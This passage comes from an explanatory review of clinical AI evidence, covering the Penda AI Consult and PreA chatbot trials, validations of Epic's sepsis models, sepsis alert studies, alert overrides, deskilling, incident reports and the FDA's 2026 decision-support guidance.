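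Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, an ambitious target for a tool that only comments on the clinician's plan. In the first study, treatment errors fell by 12.7%. Even if every treatment failure resulted from such an error, that reduction would lower the failure rate only from 2% to about 1.75%.

For a trial that compares two proportions, p₁ and p₂, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly:

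n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning the trial would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. For a fall from 2.0% to 1.8%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.0373 / 0.000004, or about 73,000 patients per group.

The basic sample-size calculation assumes that patients' results are independent, but patients who see the same officer tend to have similar results, so each one adds less information. Agweyu and colleagues allowed for this by multiplying the sample size by 1.5.

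| Fall in treatment failure | Patients per group | Patients per group, allowing for clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 3,500 |
| 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 16,200 |
| 2.0% to 1.8% | 73,000 | 110,000 |

To detect the smallest of these differences, a trial would need about 220,000 patients, equal to more than half of Penda's visits in a year. Even that difference would be worth having, because Penda would avoid about 800 treatment failures a year. Deaths and hospital admissions are rarer than treatment failures. Outside experts advised the researchers that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in these outcomes, and the researchers decided not to extend their trial.

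Researchers often measure errors in notes because errors are common enough to study with a relatively small trial. By the same formula, a trial would need only about 750 visits per group, before allowing for clusters, to detect the fall in treatment errors in the first study, from about 57% of visits to 49%. However, these errors may be only loosely related to whether patients recover. The panel judged that around half of visits contained a treatment error, yet treatment failed for only 2% of patients in the later trial. Most of these errors evidently did not lead to treatment failure within two weeks, though some, such as untreated high blood pressure, could do harm later.

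### Better notes, similar prescriptions

The experts in the randomised trial also read the notes from 2,000 visits. They rated the AI group's diagnoses, treatment plans and completeness higher, with an odds ratio of about 1.7 for each. But the researchers found little sign of better care for specific conditions. Among patients with a temperature of at least 38°C, 76% received antibiotics in the AI group and 79% in the control group. New diagnoses of high blood pressure and new treatment for it were no more common with the tool. Some of these comparisons involved only a few dozen patients, so they could have missed a real improvement.

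Spending on antibiotics fell slightly, by an adjusted 15 US cents per patient. Running the language model cost about 4 cents per patient, so the saving may have covered the computing cost. The 4 cents excludes the cost of building, maintaining and supervising the tool. The spending analysis was not part of the original plan, and the saving could reflect cheaper antibiotics as well as fewer prescriptions.

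The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, whereas the first study had found an increase of three minutes. Patients were equally satisfied in both groups.

A useful tool might not have shown a clear benefit for several reasons. Penda already audited its clinicians and gave them feedback, so there may have been less to improve than at an ordinary clinic. Officers in the two groups worked side by side and could share advice, and a software error briefly gave some control officers access to the tool. The trial also began four days after the first study ended, so any control officers who had used AI Consult in that study could have kept what they learned, which would make the groups more alike.

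### What clinicians did with red alerts

The tool can help only if clinicians act on its advice, and in the trial they often did not. The expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 91.8% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 4.0% neutral, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in 23.2%.

The panel rated whether clinicians had good reason to follow or not follow the advice, and judged 71.6% of these decisions unjustified. It did not rate the care as a whole.

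| Clinician's response to the alert | Justified | Not justified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed fully | 180 | 15 | 195 |
| Followed partly | 86 | 487 | 573 |
| Did not follow | 18 | 214 | 232 |
| Total | 284 | 716 | 1,000 |

Nearly all of the unjustified decisions (701 of 716) were failures to follow the advice fully. In the largest group, clinicians did only some of what the alert recommended. An alert can contain several recommendations, as the one about the anaemic child did, and the table doesn't distinguish clinicians who acted on only the most important one from those who made a trivial change and ignored the main point.

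The panel accepted 104 of the clinicians' departures from the advice, although it had rated only 82 of the 1,000 alerts as neutral or worse. So in at least 22 cases, it agreed with a clinician who had not fully followed advice that it considered safe and appropriate.

Some of the other departures may have had good reasons that the notes don't mention. A patient may be unable to pay for a test, or the pharmacy may have run out of the recommended drug. In the first study's survey, one clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after documenting that the patient was vomiting everything. The panel also knew what the model had advised, which may have made other choices look worse. These explanations probably cover some of the 701 cases, but are unlikely to cover most of them.

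The larger problem at Penda seems to have been that clinicians didn't fully use good advice, whereas in the experiments with planted errors they followed too much bad advice. Unlike the first study, which used coaching and rankings, the trial offered no incentives for following alerts. It therefore measured the effect of having the tool under ordinary conditions, and acting on its advice could have a larger effect. A trial that gave every clinician AI Consult and randomised the coaching would show whether following more alerts makes patients better off.

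Encouraging clinicians to follow every alert would also be risky. If 40% of Penda's visits each produced one red alert, and 4.2% of those alerts were unsafe or inappropriate, clinicians would see nearly 7,000 such alerts a year. The review also covered only red alerts, so it couldn't count problems the model missed.

### A chatbot that sees the patient first

AI Consult comments on a plan the clinician has already made, whereas PreA, a chatbot built on an OpenAI model, gives suggestions before the doctor meets the patient. PreA asks the patient about symptoms and medical history, then writes a report for the specialist with possible diagnoses, suggested tests and treatment recommendations. Tao, Zhou and colleagues tested it at two busy hospitals in western China, where many patients see a specialist without a referral (*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*,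 2026).

A trial of the chatbot PreA randomly assigned patients to use it alone, use it with help from staff, or not use it. The analysis covered 2,069 patients and 111 specialists. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes for those who did not use it, a reduction of 28.7%. Patients who used the chatbot did equally well with or without help from staff.

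Specialists spent about 15 seconds reading a PreA report and four seconds reading the control report, which slightly reduced the net saving, to about 1.1 minutes per patient. Patients also spent three and a half minutes talking to the chatbot, though they may have been waiting anyway. The saving could be quite different in a health system where consultations last 15 minutes.

Specialists rated PreA's reports 3.69 out of 5 for helping to coordinate care, compared with 1.73 for the control reports, which contained only the patient's age and sex. Almost any medical history would have been more helpful than that. A comparison with a history taken by a nurse would show whether the chatbot adds anything beyond the information it collects. Patients also found communication easier after using PreA, but they knew which group they were in, which may have influenced their answers.

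Tao and colleagues checked whether specialists were simply adopting suggestions from the PreA chatbot. They trained a program to tell the notes of patients who had used PreA from those of patients who had not, and it did no better than chance. The numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments were also similar. They call this compelling evidence against direct adoption. But specialists read the reports on the patient's phone, which made copying difficult, and many of their notes had sections missing. A specialist could also accept a wrong diagnosis from the report and write it up in her own words. Of the 72 specialists who found PreA useful for making decisions, 63 valued its diagnostic suggestions, so PreA may have influenced them in ways that could not be seen in the notes.

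The trial did not measure whether diagnoses were correct or patients recovered. Shorter consultations are a benefit if specialists reach the same decisions sooner, but not if they stop asking questions because the report looks complete.

Before the trial, the researchers tried training PreA further on recordings of local primary care consultations. On 300 simulated patients, experts rated the quality of this version's diagnoses at 2.47 out of 5, compared with 4.67 for the version without the extra training. The retrained version gave no diagnosis in 30% of cases and copied the doctors' habit of skipping questions that guidelines recommend. Penda instead adapted its tool by describing local diseases, guidelines and available tests in the prompt, which can give a model information about what a clinic is able to do without training it to copy the clinic's bad habits.

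## Evidence from deployed systems and incident reports

The two Penda studies each enrolled patients for about three months. Sepsis alerts have run in hundreds of hospitals for years, and their records cover far more patients than a trial could. These records also show that hospitals can use a poor tool for a long time without noticing.

### Epic's first sepsis model

Epic Systems supplies electronic records to more than half of US hospitals. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which regularly scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before anyone had independently evaluated it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared its scores with patient outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine.

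The AUC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The table shows the results with the alert threshold set at a score of 6.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model caught 33% of sepsis cases. It raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Even the correct alerts often added little, because only 183 of the 843 sepsis patients it flagged had not received timely antibiotics. Doctors would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one of those 183.

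Epic and University of Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model built that way learns to predict when doctors will recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss. The researchers used criteria closer to official US definitions and excluded scores generated after the clinician had acted.

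Epic replied that the researchers had set a low threshold, which would produce more false positives, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. That is true, but the model caught only a third of the cases at that threshold, and a higher one would have caught fewer.

A later University of Michigan study, described in the university's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), tested whether the model was relying on doctors' own suspicions. Among 77,000 adults, the AUC was 0.87 with scores from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 with only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 with only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. Doctors order that test when they suspect a serious infection, so the model was little better than chance before they suspected one, when a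 warning would have been most useful.

### What changed in the second version

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and a hospital can retrain it on its own patients' records. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of the model on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, each of which had retrained it. To compare the health systems, the researchers set the threshold in each so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

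| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning time | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The second version of Epic's sepsis model outperformed the first in all four systems, where the first had a PPV of 7% to 14%. It did nearly as well when researchers counted only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90. Epic therefore seems to have largely fixed the first version's worst fault.

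A hospital can't simply copy another's threshold score. At Michigan, a threshold of 37 would have caught far fewer than 60% of sepsis cases. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but its positive predictive value was lower than Oregon's because a much smaller share of its patients had sepsis.

The 60% figure also excludes patients who developed sepsis early in their visit, because Epic advises against using scores from the first hour of a visit until a blood count is available. If those cases counted as missed, the model would have caught about 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Doctors may have recognised many of these early cases on arrival without an alert.

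The results also depend on the definition of sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) scored the same predictions from a silent trial at Mass General Brigham against three definitions. The AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. At one threshold, the PPV ranged from 5.9% to 11.4%, and about a fifth of all visits would have triggered an alert.

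Dutta and colleagues conclude that the model did not get significantly worse when they used only scores from before doctors recognised sepsis. But they also found that, under the sepsis definition used to train the model, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test doctors often use when they suspect sepsis.

Most of these figures count each patient once, but a doctor may see several alerts about the same patient. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, measured the difference in a silent run at three hospitals near Boston that had not retrained the model. Counted by hospital stay, the PPV was 14.5%, or six false alerts for every true one. When the researchers checked the scores hour by hour to see whether sepsis followed within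 eight hours, the PPV fell to 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

Many hospitals mute an alert for some hours after it fires. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the hour-by-hour AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, probably because early false alerts muted later correct ones. Muting reduces interruptions, but hospitals need to check which warnings it suppresses.

### Do sepsis alerts save lives?

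The best-known evidence that responding to a sepsis alert can save lives comes from TREWS, a system developed at Johns Hopkins University. In 2022, Adams and colleagues published a two-year study of 590,736 patients at five hospitals. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, their main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (Mayo Clinic Platform, 2022) reports that in-hospital mortality, adjusted for the patient's condition, was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours.

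Every patient in this comparison had an alert, so the study can't show how they would have fared without TREWS. Patients whose alerts got a quick response may also have differed from the others. In the invented example below, clinicians respond faster to typical symptoms, and speed has no effect on survival.

| | Confirmed within three hours | Deaths | Not confirmed within three hours | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
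| Typical symptoms | 800 | 96 (12%) | 200 | 24 (12%) |
| Unusual symptoms | 400 | 80 (20%) | 600 | 120 (20%) |
| All | 1,200 | 176 (14.7%) | 800 | 144 (18.0%) |

Mortality is 3.3 percentage points lower in the group whose alerts were answered promptly only because more of its patients had typical symptoms. Adams and colleagues adjusted for recorded differences between patients, but the records may not capture how confusing a patient's symptoms were or how busy the ward was. A well-staffed ward might respond faster to alerts and also give better care in other ways.

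Randomised trials avoid this problem. In one at MetroHealth, the system showed emergency staff a sepsis flag for some patients and also notified a pharmacist. Among 598 patients with sepsis, the median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alert and 3.0 hours without it. Over the next 28 days, patients in the alert group spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 days for the other patients. The pharmacist's involvement may have contributed as much to these results as the prediction did.

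A Thai trial of a machine-learning alert found a smaller effect. The share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%, but the median time to antibiotics fell only from 50 to 46 minutes. A hospital that already treats sepsis quickly has less to gain from an alert.

The largest randomised trial tested a much simpler tool, an electronic sepsis alert that used only breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state. Arabi and colleagues (2024) introduced it in random order on 45 hospital wards in Saudi Arabia. Among about 60,000 patients, the adjusted risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alert. This is good evidence that sepsis alerts can save lives, but it doesn't show that they need machine learning to do so.

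*Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* describes a before-and-after study of emergency care in which in-hospital sepsis mortality fell by 1.9 percentage points after nurses began receiving deep-learning alerts. Other changes during the same period could have contributed. *Digital innovation in healthcare*, a study of 718,000 patients in England's health service, found that the odds of death fell by 5% to 12% after hospital trusts introduced sepsis screening. The reduction remained significant in two of the three trusts after the researchers allowed for trends that began before the screening.

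An alert can also lower the recorded death rate from sepsis without saving anyone. If a hospital diagnoses sepsis in 500 patients a year and 100 of them die, the death rate is 20%. If an alert then leads doctors to diagnose another 100 patients with mild sepsis, and two of them die, the rate falls to 17% even if the alert prevented no deaths. Dutta and colleagues raise this objection to a study by Cull and colleagues, which found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced an alert based on Epic's model.

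### When is an override a mistake?

Overriding an alert is often the right response. If 12 of every 100 alerts are correct, a clinician with perfect judgement would override the other 88. If clinicians override 95, they accept only five, so they must have dismissed at least seven correct alerts. The override rate is therefore informative only alongside the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct.

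Override rates for medication alerts vary widely. Prescribers at the Birmingham hospital overrode nearly all allergy alerts, while a 2014 study by Nanji and colleagues found that prescribers in outpatient care overrode 53% of 157,483 medication alerts. Reviewers judged about half of a sample of these overrides appropriate. They approved of 92% of the overrides of allergy alerts, but only 12% of the overrides of warnings about kidney function.

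In a 2018 study of 2,448 overridden medication alerts in intensive care, Adrian Wong and colleagues judged 82% of the overrides appropriate. They found 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones.

There is less evidence about AI alerts. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that clinicians recorded a judgement on 89% of 31,591 TREWS alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they judged. The other 62% are the closest equivalent to overrides. The confirmation rate is high for a sepsis alert, partly because the version in use alerted only after a sign of organ dysfunction appeared. This delay makes false alerts less likely but gives clinicians less time to act.

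A reviewer judging an override has to reconstruct what the clinician knew at the time. An allergy warning may be wrong because the patient has since taken the drug safely. Even if the warning is right, the drug may be the best option, and the clinician may have arranged extra monitoring. The reason the clinician selected on screen is weak evidence, since a hurried prescriber can pick the first one in the menu.

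The outcome is also a poor test of whether an override was sensible, because a patient may escape harm after a reckless override or have a reaction even when the override was reasonable. Reviewers who don't know the outcome are less likely to judge the decision by it.

### Drift and the feedback problem

A tool's performance can change suddenly. A study of 24 US hospitals found that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, daily alerts from Epic's first sepsis model rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Not all the extra alerts were false, since many COVID patients were seriously ill, but staff had to deal with all of them during a crisis.

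Drift can also be harder to see, such as when a laboratory changes the units of a test or doctors start ordering it for healthier patients. The model still produces scores, but they no longer mean the same thing. Dutta and colleagues found no drift in the second version at Mass General Brigham, but they followed it only from March to August 2024, which is too short to detect slow changes and misses most of the winter flu season.

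Successful treatment after an alert can also make the alert look like a false alarm. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 early and prevent half of the cases. The record then shows only 20 cases, so the model's positive predictive value appears to be 20% instead of 40%. If the developer retrains the model on these records, it may learn that the warning signs in the 20 patients whose sepsis was prevented were harmless. It would then give similar patients lower scores, and doctors might stop treating them early.

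The bias can also go in the opposite direction. A common definition of sepsis requires a culture order and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts a doctor to order both can help get an uncertain case recorded as sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. They found no significant change in the rate of recorded sepsis after the second version went live, which suggests the effect was small. But their hospitals had previously used the first version, so its alerts may have influenced the earlier rates.

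The silent runs at Mass General Brigham and Tufts avoid both biases, because hidden scores can't change treatment. Once clinicians can see the alerts, a hospital can't observe what would have happened without them unless it withholds some.

### Deskilling in colonoscopy

The main evidence on deskilling comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish colonoscopy centres. The centres had introduced AI that highlights possible polyps on the live video. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

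*Augmentation or erosion?* reports on 1,443 procedures by 19 experienced doctors. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained significant after adjustment for other recorded differences.

This fits the idea that doctors come to rely on the software to spot polyps and search less carefully without it. But the study was not randomised, and the patients in the later period may have had fewer adenomas. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, nearly doubled after the AI was introduced, from 795 to 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors could have missed more adenomas even if their skills were unchanged.

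Three months is also too short to show a lasting loss. The study can't show whether doctors had become less attentive, which might reverse after a few weeks without AI, or had lost the ability to recognise subtle growths, which might require retraining. *Augmentation or erosion?*, which searched the literature up to August 2026, found no other study that directly measured deskilling, so the result still needs replication.

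In one randomised trial, colonoscopists found adenomas in 54.8% of patients with AI and 40.4% without it. If the same doctors work in both groups and become less careful without AI, part of the difference could come from worse performance in the comparison group. Trials could check for this by measuring doctors' detection rates before they first use the tool.

Colonoscopy is also a visual task that doctors repeat many times a week. The study doesn't show whether a doctor who asks a language model about prescriptions will become worse at prescribing.

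### Reports of harm

Incident reports can reveal individual failures that are not visible in average results. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of device problems from manufacturers, hospitals and the public. In 2023, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues analysed 266 of these reports from 2015 to 2021 about devices that use machine learning. About 16% described harm, and 66% described a hazard that could have caused it.

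Most of the problems (82%) involved the data going into the device, such as a poor-quality image. Only 7% involved how people used the device, but those were about four times as likely to involve harm. Testing the algorithm on clean data would miss both kinds of problem.

In 2025, Lee and colleagues examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of them. The most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. A software correction can count as a recall, so a recall doesn't necessarily mean that a patient was hurt or that the product left the market. Most authorised AI devices analyse images, so these figures provide little evidence about tools that recommend treatment.

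Safety organisations also publish warnings based on expert judgement. ECRI, a US non-profit that investigates medical technology, ranked AI first on its list of health technology hazards for 2025 and the misuse of chatbots first for 2026. In one of its tests, a chatbot wrongly approved placing a surgical electrode where it could burn a patient. The rankings reflect ECRI's view of what hospitals should worry about and do not measure how many people each technology injures.

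Reports of injuries are harder to interpret. In February 2026, Reuters reported that the FDA had received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events involving TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery, since its maker added AI in 2021, compared with eight before that. The reports are unconfirmed and don't establish that the AI caused any injury. TruDi guides a surgeon's instruments, so it is only loosely comparable to software that advises on a diagnosis or a drug.

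In England, the body that handles negligence claims against the health service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor, according to a September 2026 opinion article cited in *Augmentation or erosion?*. The doctors' regulator has also received referrals about misuse of AI. These are allegations, and an investigation may find that the clinician would have made the same decision without the tool.

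### Why reports can't give a rate

To calculate how often a tool causes harm, researchers need the number of harmful events and the number of uses, but incident databases usually provide neither. Suppose one tool has 20 reports from 10 million uses and another has five reports from 100,000. The first would look worse from the report counts alone, even though the second has 25 times as many reports per use.

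The share of incidents that people report also varies. Staff may report more problems after a news story or a training session, even if the tool has not changed. They are more likely to notice a strange recommendation than a missing one. If a language model doesn't list a heart attack as a possible diagnosis and the doctor doesn't think of it either, the case may look like an ordinary missed diagnosis.

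Medical device law does not cover some tools, which can include general-purpose chatbots and software whose reasoning a clinician can check. Their makers may have no duty to report problems to a device regulator. If a doctor follows bad advice from a chatbot on her phone, the hospital may record a prescribing error without knowing that AI was involved. A lack of reports about such tools is therefore weak evidence that they are safe.

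A tool in use at a hospital can fail without anyone reporting it. At Michigan, Epic's first model raised no alert for 1,709 patients with sepsis. Researchers measured this failure only by comparing the model's scores from thousands of hospital stays with the patients' outcomes. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and can't judge from them how a model performs overall.

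## What regulators require

In the United States, a four-part legal test determines which decision support tools a company can sell without FDA review, and in January 2026 the FDA relaxed how it applies that test. American regulators have not yet decided how to treat language models that advise doctors. The European Union treats more decision support tools as medical devices but has postponed the extra duties that its AI law adds.

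### The four-part US test

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took certain software out of the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the test with dozens of examples. Software is exempt only if it meets all four criteria:

1. Inputs: it doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing. A single blood glucose result is acceptable, but a stream of readings from a continuous monitor counts as a pattern.
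2. Information: it works from medical information about the patient or from sources such as guidelines and published studies.
3. Support: it supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing her judgement. Software that advises patients doesn't qualify.
4. Review: it lets the professional review the basis for its advice independently, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

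Decision support software that fails any of the four criteria is a device, and the FDA may require evidence of safety and effectiveness before the company sells it. For example, software that designs radiotherapy plans from scans is a device because it analyses images. The FDA can decide not to enforce the rules against a type of device, which it calls enforcement discretion.

The table applies the test to three tools.

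| | Drug-interaction warning | Sepsis alert | Language model that recommends one treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Meets it | Meets it with occasional readings, fails with hourly monitoring | Meets it if it uses only text |
| Information | Meets it | Meets it with ordinary test results | Depends on its sources |
| Support | Meets it | Fails, because it signals a specific condition | Fails, but the FDA may not enforce |
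| Review | Meets it if it shows its source | Fails, because the decision is urgent | Depends on its explanation and the urgency |
| Result | Not a device | Device | Unsettled |

The interaction warning is the easy case because it matches two drug names against published information, and a doctor who doubts it can look up the interaction.

The FDA lists sepsis alerts among its examples of medical devices, reasoning that a clinician who has to act at once is unlikely to have time to study the basis for the alarm. The example doesn't mention machine learning, so it appears to cover simple alerts based on breathing rate and blood pressure as well as complex models.

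The FDA example closest to the language model is software that recommends one antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. The FDA does not intend to regulate such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria. A model that recommends an antibiotic for a mild bladder infection, and shows the guideline and the patient details that match it, might qualify. If a doctor asks the same model about a patient in septic shock, the tool probably fails the review criterion because the decision is urgent.

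How much the company must disclose about the model is harder to judge. In another FDA example, software trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The FDA classes it as a device because the developer doesn't adequately disclose the inputs, the make-up of the training data, or the factors behind each recommendation. Companies that build on someone else's language model often can't supply comparable details. A language model can cite a guideline, but its explanation may not reflect how it reached the answer.

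Whether software counts as a medical device also depends on what its maker intends it to do. A general-purpose chatbot that its maker doesn't offer for diagnosis or treatment may fall outside device law even if thousands of doctors use it for those purposes.

### What changed in January 2026

The FDA published its first final guidance on the test in 2022, replaced it on 6 January 2026 and issued a corrected version on 29 January. The guidance is not binding, but companies can use it to see which products the FDA expects to review.

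| | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation | Fails the support criterion | Still fails, but the FDA won't enforce if only one option is clinically appropriate |
| A risk score for a disease | Fails the support criterion | The FDA won't enforce for some scores |
| Time-critical advice | Fails the support criterion | Fails the review criterion, and often the support criterion too |
| Automation bias | A reason to apply the support criterion strictly | A reason to apply the review criterion strictly |

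The guidance classes software that gives a single recommendation as a device that the FDA chooses not to regulate. The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* instead describes such software as potentially outside the definition of a device. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), two lawyers who advise device companies, point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that classing the software as a device lets the FDA withdraw the concession later. A developer could build a product under the policy and then find that it needs a review after all.

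How the FDA regulates risk scores depends on the time frame and the data. It won't enforce its rules against software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it remains under FDA oversight. In the webinar *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) attributed this to the review criterion. The FDA also permits estimates of death 90 days or a year after a lung transplant. The guidance gives no cut-off between 24 hours and 90 days, so developers can't tell from it whether a seven-day prediction is subject to oversight.

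Moving time-critical use to a different criterion changed little in practice, because software has to meet all four. The new guidance also lets developers give less detail about how a tool works. They can summarise their methods at a level that suits the user and put the information that matters most for the decision first.

Cooley criticises the FDA for citing only a 2004 paper from an aerospace conference to support its concern about automation bias. That is thin support, but the concern is sound, since experiments have repeatedly found that clinicians fail to notice wrong advice. Most of those experiments gave clinicians plenty of time, so they are weaker evidence for the FDA's more specific claim that urgency makes automation bias worse.

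### Clearer rules or weaker review?

Marty Makary, the FDA's commissioner at the time, said the revision would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The best argument for it concerns software that gives a single recommendation. The law firm Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) reports that critics of the 2022 version said it made developers add artificial choices even where guidelines pointed to one best treatment. Those extra choices could harm patients if a hurried doctor picked one. The revision's new examples also show developers of long-term risk scores more clearly what they can sell without a review.

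The objection to the FDA's new guidance is that some tools now reach patients with less outside scrutiny. Gonzalez and Newberger, who think the FDA has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, still ask whether it has put innovation ahead of patient safety. They warn that risk scores and likely diagnoses that nobody has properly validated can endanger patients. Epic's first sepsis model came into wide use without independent validation. Sepsis alerts still count as medical devices under the new guidance, but a model that predicts complications over the next year could have similar faults and avoid FDA review.

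The review criterion requires that clinicians be able to check the advice, but it doesn't require them to do so. Supporters can point out that the criterion still applies to these tools, but a doctor can read a list of the data a model used without being able to tell whether the model weighed them correctly.

Covington notes that the guidance never defines "clinically appropriate". If a model recommends only one antibiotic when a doctor would consider either of two reasonable, the exception doesn't seem to apply. A language model may answer thousands of questions, some with one suitable option and some with several, so its developer can't easily know in advance whether the product qualifies.

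The FDA issued the revision without asking for public comment, whereas it based the 2022 version on comments on a 2019 draft. Gonzalez and Newberger call the omission unusual for changes that were more than minor. Hospitals and patient groups therefore had no formal chance to raise problems such as the missing definition before the policy took effect. Anyone can comment on the guidance now, but the FDA may not act on a comment until it next revises the document.

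### Later FDA action on language models

The January guidance mentions AI only as one of several methods a developer might describe. On 18 August 2026, the FDA released a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The FDA states on its web page for the paper that the document is not guidance and does not change policy.

The paper suggests judging risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. A tool that only supplies a risk score would be near the bottom of the independence scale, and one that prescribes a drug by itself would be near the top. A less independent tool can still be more dangerous, as when one answers questions about chemotherapy and another automatically sends flu vaccine reminders.

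Because nobody can test every question a user might ask, the FDA is considering an approach modelled on how doctors qualify. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two stages. In the first, the developer would test the model's clinical knowledge, communication and safety without involving patients. In the second, it would have to confirm that the product works in realistic conditions. The evidence could range from past patient records or a silent trial to a randomised trial. The choice matters because good advice on written cases has not always led to better outcomes for patients.

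The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty about a product before it goes on sale if the company monitored it closely afterwards. This could bring useful tools to patients sooner. But incident reports alone would miss many failures, so the company would also have to compare the model's advice with what happened to patients.

Many products run on a language model from another company, which may update it at any time. The FDA would hold the maker of the finished product responsible for testing it, and asks how that maker could detect and respond to updates. The agency also suggests that model developers could voluntarily give it information about their models, which device makers could then cite with permission.

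The FDA's discussion paper doesn't settle which language-model tools are devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA published an action plan two years after its 2019 discussion paper on AI devices, and the main guidance came years after that.

Meanwhile, the FDA is dealing with individual products. In 2026 it gave "breakthrough" status to at least two tools that draft reports on chest X-rays, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The status is meant to speed up development and review, but it doesn't permit a company to sell the product. These tools are clearly devices because they analyse images, while a chatbot that works only from text is harder to classify.

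The FDA received hundreds of comments on the discussion paper, and the comment period closed on 19 October (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales in principle but warns that a poorly designed system could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026).

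### Disclosing how a predictive tool was built

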